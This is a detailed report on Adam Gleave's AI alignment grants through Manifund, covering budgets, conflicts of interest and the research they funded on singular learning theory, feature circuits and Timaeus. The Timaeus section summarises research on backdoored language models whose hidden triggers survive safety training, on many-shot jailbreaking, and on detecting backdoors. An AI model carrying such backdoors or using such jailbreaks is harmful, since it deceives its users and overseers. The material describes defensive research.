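# Adam Gleave's AI alignment grants through Manifund: what was funded, why, and what came of it

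## How the budget worked and where the money went

Adam Gleave is the co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Between July 2023 and February 2025, Gleave also made eight known grants, totalling $237,632 of other people's money, through Manifund, a website where experts direct charitable funds and publish their reasons for each grant. Seven of them, worth $137,632, appear in the ledger on Gleave's Manifund profile as of late November 2024. The eighth, $100,000 to the AI policy organisation SaferAI, came a few months later.

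Gleave had made grants before, as a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for work on risks to humanity's long-run future. Gleave held that role from February 2020 to January 2022, while working on a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, under the AI researcher Stuart Russell. FAR.AI also runs FAR.Labs, a co-working space for AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. One grant recipient's founder worked there and another recipient was considering renting a desk. Gleave disclosed both ties in the grant records.

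### From donor to recipient

Manifund's word for a person in Gleave's position is "regrantor". A grant that a regrantor recommends and Manifund approves is a "regrant". The idea came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which gave out about $100 million in six months of 2022 before FTX collapsed. Manifund started its own, much smaller version in the summer of 2023 with 14 regrantors and about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor. As Manifund described it at the launch, a regrant goes through these steps:

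1. A donor gives money to Manifund's parent charity, a registered US non-profit, and divides it among regrantors of the donor's choice.
2. A regrantor finds something to fund, usually by talking to the person who would receive the money. Applicants can also post proposals on the site for any regrantor or member of the public to support.
3. The regrantor commits part of the budget and writes a public explanation.
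4. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission.
5. On approval, the money moves to the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it.

In practice, the regrantor alone decides which grants to make, and Manifund's review is mostly a legal check. Manifund gives the regrantor's donors no veto over individual grants because it thinks the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better. Under its current rules, Manifund can refuse a grant for any reason, but it promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. As a US charity, it cannot pay for political campaigns.

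Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks, but small things could delay them. On the page for Skalse's $1,500 grant, *Travel funding for International Conference on Learning Representations*, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen apologized to Skalse. He had been waiting for Skalse to open an account and then didn't notice when Skalse did. Recipients' ledgers show the last step, withdrawing the money. Lintz received $38,952 and withdrew all of it about a month later.

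Manifund's conflict-of-interest rules are permissive. Regrantors may even fund their own projects, subject to closer scrutiny. When Chen approved the 2024 grant to the research group Timaeus for *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, he wrote on the project's page that Manifund does not generally require regrantors to be free of conflicts as long as they disclose them, and that it would very likely support Gleave in a grant to FAR.AI itself. None of the eight known grants went to FAR.AI.

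### What the regrantor publishes

Manifund's form for publicly explaining a grant has four headings: "Main points in favor of this grant", "Donor's main reservations", "Process for deciding amount" and "Conflicts of interest". The last includes a prompt to disclose any romantic, professional, financial, housemate or family relationship with the recipient. Gleave filled in all four at length for the first grant, to Farrugia-Roberts for *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*. His reservations run longer than the points in favour, and in the note on the amount he compares the salary with PhD stipends and with pay at other alignment organisations.

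Gleave completed the form for only the three earliest of the seven grants in the ledger. The other four have a shorter free-text comment. A likely reason is that Gleave set up the first three project pages, which describe the recipients in the third person, while most of the later money went to proposals that the applicants had written and posted themselves. The four grants without a completed form add up to $100,602, nearly three quarters of the seven-grant total, and Gleave did not explain how any of their amounts were decided. For Timaeus, the largest of the four, Gleave listed two conflicts of interest in a separate comment.

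Manifund publishes all of this because it wants outsiders to be able to comment on grants, hold regrantors to account and see whose judgement turns out well. By 2025 it was also saying that a public endorsement from a respected researcher helps a young organisation raise its next round, and it credits early comments by two other regrantors with helping Timaeus do so. When Chen approved Gleave's first grant, he thought that applicants who could read each other's budgets would also have a better idea of what salary to ask for.

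One reader of the launch announcement thought that certain details, such as a grantee's medical expenses, should be visible only to donors. Another pointed out that a public grant page exposes a person with a rare name more than a John Smith, because anyone who searches for the rare name will find the page, and that this could skew who applies. Manifund replied that it might well change course (it guessed a 30% chance within a year), but it has kept the rule that grants be public. It refers people to other funders if their grants are too sensitive to publish, so Gleave's record on the site doesn't include any grant that needed to stay private.

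### The grants and the two budgets

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Six weeks' salary to write an introduction to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn | $10,530 | July 2023 |
| Can Rager | Research stipend for work on finding circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out identifiable tasks | $25,000 | About January 2024 |
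| Joar Skalse | Travel to a machine learning conference in Vienna | $1,500 | May 2024 |
| An early-career researcher | Travel to present a safety paper at ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing | $1,650 | About June 2024 |
| Timaeus | Research applying singular learning theory to AI safety | $50,000 | About August or September 2024 |
| Two researchers joining Yoshua Bengio's team at Mila, an AI institute | Relocation to Montreal | $10,000 | About September 2024 |
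| Alex Lintz | Pay for past work on an AI safety advocacy group, and support between jobs | $38,952 | About August or September 2024 |
| **Total in the ledger** | | **$137,632** | |
| SaferAI | General support | $100,000 | February 2025 |

Most of the dates are approximate because the ledger shows them as a number of months before the day of viewing. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online database of grant records, lists the exact date of Skalse's grant as 3 May 2024.

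Most of these grants are of the kinds that Manifund considers its speciality. A researcher who needs a plane ticket, or a few months' pay between jobs, often cannot apply to a foundation the way a charity with its own fundraising staff can. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* lists travel, career changes, independent researchers and early-stage organisations among the best uses of a regrantor's money, and Gleave funded all four. *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's dashboard of every regrant, lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, and Gleave's eight account for a little under 5% of that money.

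The ledger splits into two budgets. Manifund credited Gleave with $400,000 in 2023. Out of this came the grants to Farrugia-Roberts and Rager:

$10,530 + $25,000 = $35,530

That is about 9% of the budget. The remaining $364,470 went back to Manifund in about April or May 2024. At around the same time Manifund credited the account with $225,000, and over the next four or five months Gleave made five grants from it:

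$1,500 + $1,650 + $50,000 + $10,000 + $38,952 = $102,102

This left $122,898, which is the balance on the profile in late November 2024.

### The money that went back

Neither Gleave nor Manifund appears to have publicly explained why the $364,470 was returned. The closest either came was Manifund's review of 2023, which described how it had funded its five large regrantors, including Gleave. Each had a maximum budget of about $400,000, or about $2 million in total, but they shared a pool of only $1.4 million. The others could therefore spend the whole pool before a slower regrantor had used their full budget.

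Until the last weeks of the year, a large part of the pool apparently looked likely to go unspent. Then Gleave and two other regrantors, Dan Hendrycks and Evan Hubinger, seem to have sent in a series of late recommendations. Manifund says it gave out all the money and had to reject two recommendations it would normally have approved. If that is right, the $364,470 was probably an unused spending limit that Manifund cancelled a few months later, and most of the cash behind it had already gone to other people's projects.

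Manifund wrote in its review that the three late regrantors made use of their remaining budgets, but Gleave's ledger shows only one grant around the turn of the year, for $25,000. Manifund may have been speaking loosely about the three together. Another possible explanation is that one of the rejected recommendations was Gleave's, since Manifund did not name the regrantors who made them.

Within a week of the launch, Manifund guessed that spending was slow at first because regrantors were busy and write-ups took time, and because of "funder chicken", where each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. In its year-end review, Manifund settled on regrantors being busy, at least for the large ones. The anonymous donor had picked well-known people who were in demand elsewhere, $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time, and the work was unpaid. This plausibly applies to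 someone running a research organisation, but it is Manifund's view of the group, and Gleave has not given a reason.

The $225,000 may have been new money, since the anonymous donor had told Manifund in September 2023 that a second year was possible. It may equally have been part of the old allocation, taken out and put back at a lower figure. The ledger labels both deposits "Manifund Bank", so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Adding the deposits together gives $625,000, but that total may count some money twice and so overstate both what Gleave had to give and what he left unspent.

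### The SaferAI grant and after

In February 2025 Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on methods and standards for managing the risks of AI systems. It was the largest of the eight grants, twice the size of the one to Timaeus. According to its project page on Manifund, SaferAI planned to spend the next $300,000 it raised on machine learning researchers to build models of AI risk, a pool of research assistants, more time from senior advisers, and a salary for its executive director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants.

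The SaferAI grant is the only one of Gleave's that Manifund has publicly second-guessed. Jesse Richardson's 2025 review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, put it among three past grants that "maybe weren't a good fit for regranting". Richardson thought SaferAI was doing good work but growing faster than its fairly inexperienced leadership could manage, a worry Gleave had also raised when making the grant. Extra money does less for an organisation that is also short of management. SaferAI also already had several other funders. In his own comments on the review, Chen saw a pattern in the three cases, each a grant of $100,000 or more to an established organisation from one extremely busy regrantor, but he added that busy people are often busy because they are good.

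Gleave stood by the grant, telling Manifund that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups in the EU to have gained any traction and the only one that came to mind in France. SaferAI also could not take money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. This restriction strengthens the case for the grant somewhat, because Manifund's main test for a regrant is whether the money reaches work that would otherwise go unfunded, and an organisation cut off from a major funder is more likely to pass. It does not address the worry about management, which Richardson held with low confidence and without knowing the SaferAI team.

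After the SaferAI grant, the second budget would have had $22,898 left if no other money moved in or out. There is no sign that Gleave spent it. Manifund's dashboard lists 146 regrants from April 2025 to June 2026, and none is Gleave's. Gleave was also not among the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025, when it said it was looking for people who could put in five or more hours a month. In November 2026, Manifund still listed Gleave as a regrantor, with the note "I am no longer active on this platform".

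## Two research stipends, July 2023 to early 2024

Gleave's first two grants each paid a junior researcher for a few weeks or months of work. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts got $10,530 in July 2023 to write a literature review and never finished it, though the six weeks of work helped start a different paper. Can Rager got $25,000 around January 2024 for experiments on language models. The experiments led to a prominent paper, but the work was already under way when the money arrived.

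### A review of singular learning theory

Farrugia-Roberts had surveyed the literature on singular learning theory (SLT) for a master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, but hadn't written the survey up for other people. The grant was to pay his salary for six free weeks between two research jobs while he turned the survey into an introduction for newcomers.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed SLT over more than two decades. It covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss measures how badly the model does with a given setting. Conventional theory assumes a single best setting, with the loss curving upward from it in every direction like the inside of a bowl. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between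 Statistical Mechanics*, calls such a model regular and every other model singular. In a singular model, the best settings can form long valleys that can cross each other or come to a point.

The central quantity in SLT is the learning coefficient, λ. In a model with one parameter, w, whose best value is 0, λ describes how quickly the range of w where the loss stays below a small number ε shrinks as ε does. If the loss is w², the range runs from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), and if the loss is w⁴, from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, and the ratio between them grows as ε shrinks. The learning coefficient is the exponent, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. The flatter minimum has the lower coefficient, and in SLT it counts as the simpler model because more of its parameter settings work equally well.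 Steepness alone doesn't change the coefficient. The range is narrower for a loss of 100w² than for w², but it still shrinks as ε^(1/2).

Watanabe's free energy formula shows why this matters for learning. For a region of parameter settings whose best member has average loss L on n training examples, the formula is, leaving out smaller terms:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

A Bayesian learner assigns probability to all settings according to how well they explain the data, and most of that probability falls in the region with the lowest F. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity, and accuracy counts for more as the data grow. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.30 and a coefficient of 10, while another has a loss of 0.29 and a coefficient of 20. They tie when 0.01n = 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples. Below that number, most of the probability is in the simpler region, and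 above it, most of the probability shifts quite suddenly to the more accurate one. Many SLT researchers suspect that the sudden changes in real networks during training have a similar cause.

Most SLT results are about this ideal learner, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps downhill on the loss. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges that the settings this method finds are not necessarily the ones a Bayesian learner would favour.

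### Gleave's doubts and the salary

Gleave was keener on the review than on the theory. Interest in SLT had risen sharply among alignment researchers, and a good introduction could save many of them time. A scholarly review would also reach machine learning researchers outside alignment. Farrugia-Roberts knew the literature and had a lot of teaching experience.

Gleave accepted that traditional learning theory needs replacing, because its predictions contradict what happens in deep networks. But he wrote that "grandiose theories pop up now and again" and rarely work out. His example was the neural tangent kernel, a theory that had been fashionable the year before. It treats a very wide network as a much simpler model whose features stay fixed during training, which makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out much of what real networks learn. He was also wary because SLT had existed for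 decades before machine learning researchers took it up. He said the grant was not an endorsement of SLT, which he did not understand well enough to judge. Funding a review is reasonable from that position, since it makes the theory easier for sceptics to check as well as for enthusiasts to learn. The review could also draw newcomers into a dead end, a risk acknowledged on the project page.

Gleave also saw a "non-trivial backfire risk" because a better understanding of neural networks would speed up AI development in general, but he thought it would help safety more. Engineers can get a system to work most of the time by trial and error, but they probably need theory, even approximate theory, to give strong guarantees. The argument is plausible, but it depends on developers using the theory for guarantees when they could use it to make training cheaper.

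Gleave paid the full amount that Farrugia-Roberts asked for, a salary of $91,260 a year for six weeks:

$91,260 × 6/52 = $10,530

Gleave compared this with US PhD stipends of about $50,000 and with pay at alignment non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Redwood Research's official filings listed a salary of at least $140,000 for a machine learning researcher, and FAR.AI paid research engineers $80,000 to $175,000. Farrugia-Roberts would work from Australia, where Gleave found a median salary of $54,000 for tech jobs, but short-term contractors often earn up to double the rate of permanent staff.

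Gleave, who runs an alignment organisation, also thought that independent researchers should generally earn less than staff at such organisations, because most people get more done in an organisation where they have mentors, and many of these organisations are short of money. Austin Chen of Manifund agreed that independent work is usually less productive, but said he hadn't connected this with pay. On the page of another regrant, Chen put the going rate for junior independent safety researchers at about $100,000 a year and called it "kind of low", because most of them could start at Google on about $190,000. Gleave's argument was instead about how much research the money buys.

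Gleave disclosed that he had supervised Farrugia-Roberts in a 2021 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and had kept working with him, fairly lightly, until the project's publication. The project page cites a joint first-author paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as evidence of Farrugia-Roberts's ability. ML Anthology, a database of machine learning papers, lists only one ICML paper by him, which Gleave co-authored. Gleave therefore knew the applicant's work unusually well but was not an independent judge of it.

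### What the six weeks produced

In the first half of 2024 Farrugia-Roberts reported that he had recruited some co-authors and sketched the review, but had written little of it. "I consider this project to have failed," he wrote. He still hoped to finish it later that year without more funding.

There is no sign that he did. ML Anthology lists five publications by him, and none is a review of SLT. Other people have written partial substitutes. Farrugia-Roberts pointed to a 2022 summary by Watanabe and to two papers on measuring the learning coefficient that contain good introductions. Watanabe's 2024 review is another overview, but it is written for theoretical physicists. In February 2025, *You Are What You Eat* still referred readers to Watanabe's 2022 summary and a 2023 paper by Susan Wei and colleagues, so the accessible introduction Gleave wanted to fund probably still didn't exist.

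The rest of the six weeks went better. Farrugia-Roberts learned to run experiments on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which some researchers can use for free, and taught other alignment researchers to do the same. He also replicated an earlier experiment on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a pattern from its input without any change to its parameters. The replication became the basis for a joint paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

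The paper, called *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* in an intermediate version, examines whether the learning coefficient can reveal when a network's inner workings change during training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 and learned to solve made-up linear regression problems from examples in its input. At many points in training, the team estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the learning coefficient for the area around the network's current parameters. They ran a random search near those parameters and compared the average loss it found with the loss at the starting point. The estimate is low when the search easily finds settings that are about as good.

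Hoogland and colleagues plotted the estimates over time and treated each plateau in the curve as a boundary between two stages, which gave five stages per model. They then looked for a recognisable change in each stage. In its first 900 steps, the language model learned which word fragments tend to follow which. Up to about step 6,500, it learned common longer sequences. By step 17,000, it had formed an "induction circuit", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predicts that the same continuation will follow again. The regression model first learned to ignore its examples and predict the average, then learned to use them, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs. The team found no significant change in the fifth stage of either model.

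Strikingly, most of these changes showed up in a single number that is computed without any knowledge of what the model is learning. The experiments do not establish that changes in the loss landscape cause changes in the model, a question the authors left to future work. The published title, which replaced "Drives" with "and", therefore suits the evidence better than the earlier one. The LLC also fell during some stages, meaning that the model became simpler, which no current theory of how networks develop explains.

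Farrugia-Roberts was one of six authors. Daniel Murfet had the idea of dividing training into stages this way, and Jesse Hoogland and George Wang led the experiments. Farrugia-Roberts helped with the regression experiments and led the writing of the later text. He did part of the work as an independent researcher "sponsored by private individuals", a phrase that may well refer to this grant. Hoogland went on to lead Timaeus, the SLT research group that Gleave funded in 2024. Some version of the paper would probably have appeared without the grant, though perhaps later.

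Whether the grant failed depends on what it was for. Farrugia-Roberts had pitched it to Gleave as a way to fill the gap between jobs while doing something useful for alignment, and he thinks it did that. Gleave was most excited about the review and wrote the public project page around it, so the page mainly describes what he hoped to get.

### Rager's plan to find circuits

By late 2023 researchers could find a network's circuits automatically. They usually described these circuits in terms of neurons, the network's individual units, but a neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. One way around this problem is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity inside the first as a sum of "features", with a penalty in training so that only a few are active at a time. People can often describe a feature in a few words, such as "plural noun". Rager wanted to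 know whether circuits made of features would be easier to find and understand than circuits made of neurons.

Gleave called this an "obvious next step" that nobody else seemed to be taking. Rager had worked on automatic circuit discovery before and would collaborate with Samuel Marks, a postdoctoral researcher, and David Bau, who runs a respected interpretability lab at Northeastern University. Gleave's reservations were that Rager had a limited track record and that the project was high-risk, high-reward. According to Manifund's project page, Bau might also be short of time, and Marks, whose PhD was in mathematics, might lack engineering experience.

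Gleave based the amount on earlier grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which suggested $6,000 to $9,000 a month for junior independent researchers. He went towards the top of the range because Rager might have to pay for an office and would spend part of the time in the expensive Bay Area. At that rate, $25,000 lasts about three months. Farrugia-Roberts's salary of $7,605 a month would have been in the middle of the range.

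Gleave disclosed a conflict of interest because Rager might rent a desk at FAR.Labs. He said that renting one was not a condition of the grant, that he had encouraged Rager to look at other offices, and that one more member would make no real difference to FAR.AI's finances.

### How *Sparse Feature Circuits* works

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) released the first version of the resulting paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in March 2024. Their method works as follows:

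1. Train sparse autoencoders on a language model, or download existing ones. Whatever an autoencoder fails to reproduce stays in the calculation as an "error" term, so that nothing is lost.
2. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number that captures the behaviour of interest. Here it is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is".
3. Estimate how much that number would change if a single feature took the value it has on the other input. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the method multiplies the change in the feature by the slope of the number with respect to it. Averaging the slope over ten points between the two values makes the estimate more accurate.
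4. Keep the features with large effects, then do the same for the connections between them. What remains is the circuit.

The final version, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) published at the machine learning conference ICLR, applies this to Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has over 2 billion. The main test was subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. The team replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's ability remained. About 100 features and error terms accounted for most of that ability in Pythia, and about 500 in Gemma. It took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half.

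This comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. One error term can carry far more information than one neuron, and removing the most important error terms badly disrupts the model. The circuits that the team examined by hand were also much less complete. In Pythia, the circuit for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have" contains 86 parts and accounts for only 21% of the model's performance. Its mechanism is still easy to follow. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the middle clause begins and ends and carry the subject's number past it, and the rest make the matching verb more likely.

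### Removing an unwanted cue

In the most practical experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could do perfectly in training by looking only at gender. The team found the classifier's circuit, read each feature's most typical examples, and switched off the features that a person judged irrelevant to the job (55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma). They then retrained the final layer on the same biased data.

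The table shows accuracy on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. In the gender columns, 50% means the classifier's answers no longer track gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
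| Before any removal | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Earlier method (concept bottleneck probing) | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

After retraining, both classifiers did nearly as well as ones that had learned from balanced data. Switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect. Switching off neurons instead of features worked poorly. When the team switched off the neurons most responsible for the gender cue, accuracy for the worst group reached only 41.5% in Pythia and fell to 5.6% in Gemma, because those neurons also helped to identify the profession. In Gemma, though, removing features without retraining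 did worse than the earlier method, so retraining matters a lot there. The experiment is also an easy case, because anyone reading the features already knows that gender has nothing to do with the job. Choosing what to remove would be harder if the reader didn't know what the unwanted cue might look like.

The team also built a pipeline that sorts a large body of text into thousands of narrow behaviours, such as continuing a numbered list, and finds a circuit for each. They wrote that evaluating these circuits is "an important open problem".

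### Later evidence

Rager later thanked Manifund's donors and described the paper as an ICLR 2025 "spotlight" that had informed work across the field. The conference's site lists the paper, by Marks and colleagues, as an oral presentation, which is usually a more selective category than a spotlight. Other researchers took up the method. Lovis Heindrich, another Manifund grantee, planned to build on it before studying how well autoencoder features generalise.

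David Udell and collaborators tried to use the method to explain fully how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes ordinary phrases, and concluded that the method could not do this. They took five prompts, including "To be or not to be, that is the", and looked at the feature with the most influence on each prediction. By their count, only two of the five features matched the model's top choice of next word, and the features feeding into those two made little sense. The sample was very small, and one of the misses was arguably close, a feature for surnames that go with "Michael" when the model's answer was "Jordan". Udell's team also used the plain slope, although Marks and colleagues had found the ten-point average more accurate in the early layers. Even so, the result fits with the 21% figure above, since the method is good at finding parts that matter but those parts can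 fall well short of explaining what the model does.

### What the stipend changed

A paper on feature circuits would probably have come out without Gleave's money. The project page mentions preliminary circuits for subject-verb agreement, which is the subject of the paper's first experiments. Marks, one of its two lead authors, already had funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the foundation awarded $116,072 in September 2023 for his position in Bau's lab. Rager was the only one of the six authors without a university post, and the paper credits "Manifund Regrants" with supporting him.

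The stipend more plausibly affected the classifier experiment. The plan on the project page was to go beyond subject-verb agreement and isolate one concept inside a model from another that closely tracks it. Separating profession from gender in the biographies is a test of that kind, and the Pythia results were already in the March 2024 version, about three months after the grant, which is roughly how long $25,000 would have lasted. Without the stipend, Rager might have found other support, or his collaborators might have run the experiment more slowly.

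The grant may also have helped Rager stay in the field. *Sparse Coding*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, lists him as a co-author of two later papers on evaluating sparse autoencoders, both with Marks. One, SAEBench, presents a set of standard tests for comparing these autoencoders.

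## The 2024 grant to Timaeus

In mid-2024 Timaeus, a research group led by Jesse Hoogland, asked for $670,000 on Manifund. It raised $80,680, including $50,000 from Gleave, his largest grant up to then. Timaeus completed none of the four projects as proposed, but it published related work with other funders' money. In 2026 it merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which has a grant of up to $160 million.

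### What Timaeus had shown

Timaeus launched in October 2023 to work on singular learning theory (SLT) and developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Most interpretability research studies networks that have finished training. In the Manifund proposal that raised money for its first months, the team said it suspected that training consists largely of phase transitions, sudden changes in which new structure appears. It gave itself six months to find out whether this idea could support a research programme.

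By mid-2024 the team had found such transitions in very small models. Larger ones changed more gradually, but the LLC still revealed stages, as in the paper Farrugia-Roberts worked on. Team members and collaborators had also estimated the LLC in models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters. Timaeus called this a success and thought the LLC was ready for models with billions. The evidence supported only the narrower claim that the LLC picks up changes in fairly small models that the loss alone can miss.

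### The restricted LLC and the four projects

The ordinary LLC covers a whole network and all its training data, while a restricted LLC covers one part of the network, one kind of data, or both. To estimate a restricted LLC, researchers freeze the other weights, vary the chosen ones, and measure the loss on the chosen data. Like the ordinary LLC, it measures how fast the range of good settings shrinks as the tolerance on the loss shrinks. If halving a small tolerance cuts that range to a quarter, the LLC is 2. A high value means the weights need precise settings to do well on that data, which suggests they hold a lot of information about it.

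In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tried this on the attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Heads with similar functions had similar LLC curves over training. Two heads that both continue repeated sequences ended with almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. Consistent with this, switching that head off did the most damage to predictions in text with a code-like structure. Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so the ranking of two heads is more trustworthy than their exact values.

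Timaeus proposed four projects:

1. Simplicity bias. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had planted a backdoor in a language model, a harmful behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Training against the behaviour failed to remove it and taught the model to respond to a more exact trigger. They suspected that training favours simple changes. Timaeus wanted to study this with restricted LLCs.
2. Backdoor detection. A model with a backdoor may compute differently on inputs that look nearly the same, and an LLC restricted to those inputs might show it.
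3. Many-shot jailbreaking. An attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a chatbot giving harmful answers until the real chatbot does the same. Timaeus planned to study how the model's way of computing changes along the prompt. It had ideas for adapting the free energy formula, but gave restricted LLCs no specific role here.
4. An understanding-based evaluation. Most safety tests look only at a model's behaviour. Timaeus wanted one that also examines how the model computes, using restricted LLCs on large open models with planted backdoors or planted deception.

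The $670,000 was meant to last eight months. Just over half was for researchers and research assistants, and $55,000 was for computing.

### Gleave's case for the team

Gleave backed Timaeus more for its team than for its theory. He wrote that it had quickly built a strong team that worked well together and produced a lot of research and outreach. He also gave it some credit for popularizing the study of neural networks during training, and mentioned similar work at EleutherAI, another research group.

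Gleave had not had time to evaluate the research in depth, and wrote that he "would not want people to defer to me on this point". A year after funding an introduction to SLT, he still didn't understand it well enough to judge whether the approach could work, and repeated his worry about elegant theories that explain little. If SLT turned out to be a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and move to something else worth doing.

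This is a sensible way to fund research that the funder can't assess, since a good team can drop a bad idea and pursue a better one. But the team has to notice that the idea is bad, and a group founded around one theory has more reason than most to carry on with it. Manifund now quotes Gleave's praise on its page about regranting but omits his request not to defer.

### Whether disclosure was enough

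Gleave disclosed two ties to Timaeus. He informally advised the organization, meeting its members about once a month, but he had no seat on its board and nobody there reported to him. Hoogland also worked from FAR.Labs, and if Timaeus hired more people in the Bay Area, they would probably work there too, which would bring FAR.AI a little money. Chen thanked Gleave for the disclosure and approved the grant.

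There is a good case that disclosure was enough. The possible income was small, and Gleave's advisory role is presumably how he knew the team worked well together. Banning regrantors from funding people they advise would rule out many of the grants they are best placed to make. Other funders had already backed Timaeus, and anyone who distrusted Gleave's opinion could discount it.

But discounting an opinion helps most when readers have other evidence. Here the published case was an adviser's favourable view of a team he advised, with no assessment of its research. In approving the grant, Chen cited other regrantors' excitement the year before and didn't mention the closer scrutiny that Manifund promises in such cases. Disclosure also doesn't help applicants who lose out to a better-connected group. A short opinion from someone who knew SLT and had no tie to Timaeus would have answered most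 of these objections.

Chen's remark that Manifund would very likely support even a regrant to FAR.AI is harder to defend. Manifund generally stops regrantors from paying their own salaries, but Gleave would still be funding his own organisation, and the only independent check would come from Manifund staff who have promised to defer strongly to him.

### What became of the projects

In August 2026 Hoogland closed the Manifund project and published an account of the results. Timaeus had not tried to complete all four projects, partly because it raised little of the money it sought and partly because its priorities changed. Its other funders included the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

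Timaeus started with the understanding-based evaluation, in partnership with AISI. It was meant to distinguish a model that had memorised a benchmark from one that had learned the underlying skill, even if both got the same score. By early 2025 the team could estimate the LLC in models with billions of parameters and expected to finish in March. Timaeus never published the project. Hoogland wrote that other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, which made the project less valuable.

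Some of what remained went into a paper that AISI funded. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared the LLC with a more practical sign of complexity, how coarsely one can round a model's parameters before it gets noticeably worse. A model with a low LLC has more room around its parameters, so rounding should hurt it less. For a model with d parameters and an allowed rise in loss of ε, the theory puts the bits needed per parameter at roughly

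(LLC / d) × log₂(1/ε)

The team tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters and at many points in training. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its LLC (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fits leave out some points, and both quantities grow during training, so a shared trend could explain part of the match. LLC estimates also remain sensitive to the settings of the search that produces them. The result is still good evidence that the LLC measures something real in models far larger than any Timaeus had worked with in mid-2024, though it is a long way from a safety evaluation.

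Timaeus did not build a backdoor detector, but Hoogland wrote that someone else had successfully used the Bayesian influence function, a close relative of the data-restricted LLC, to detect backdoors. He didn't name the work, but the description fits *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani at the University of Melbourne. Their detector starts from a small set of inputs that the user trusts. It makes many small changes to the model's parameters and records how the loss on each input changes. The loss on a normal input tends to rise and fall with the loss on the trusted inputs. This correlation is weaker when an input contains a backdoor trigger, because the model relies on different internal mechanisms to process it.

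On a standard set of attacks on image models, the detector averaged an effectiveness rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, it ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one at least about 98% of the time, even when the attacker had disguised the model's internal activity. These were all planted backdoors, so the method may do less well on bad behaviour that arises by itself. Timaeus did contribute to the tool, since Hoogland co-wrote *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2026) with Kreer, Wu and colleagues, which introduced the version the Melbourne team adapted.

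The conceptual work on simplicity bias became the position paper *You Are What You Eat*. It uses the free energy formula to argue that, with limited data, training could settle on a simple, misaligned solution even if the aligned one fits the data better. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) then tried to control which solution a network learns by changing its training data.

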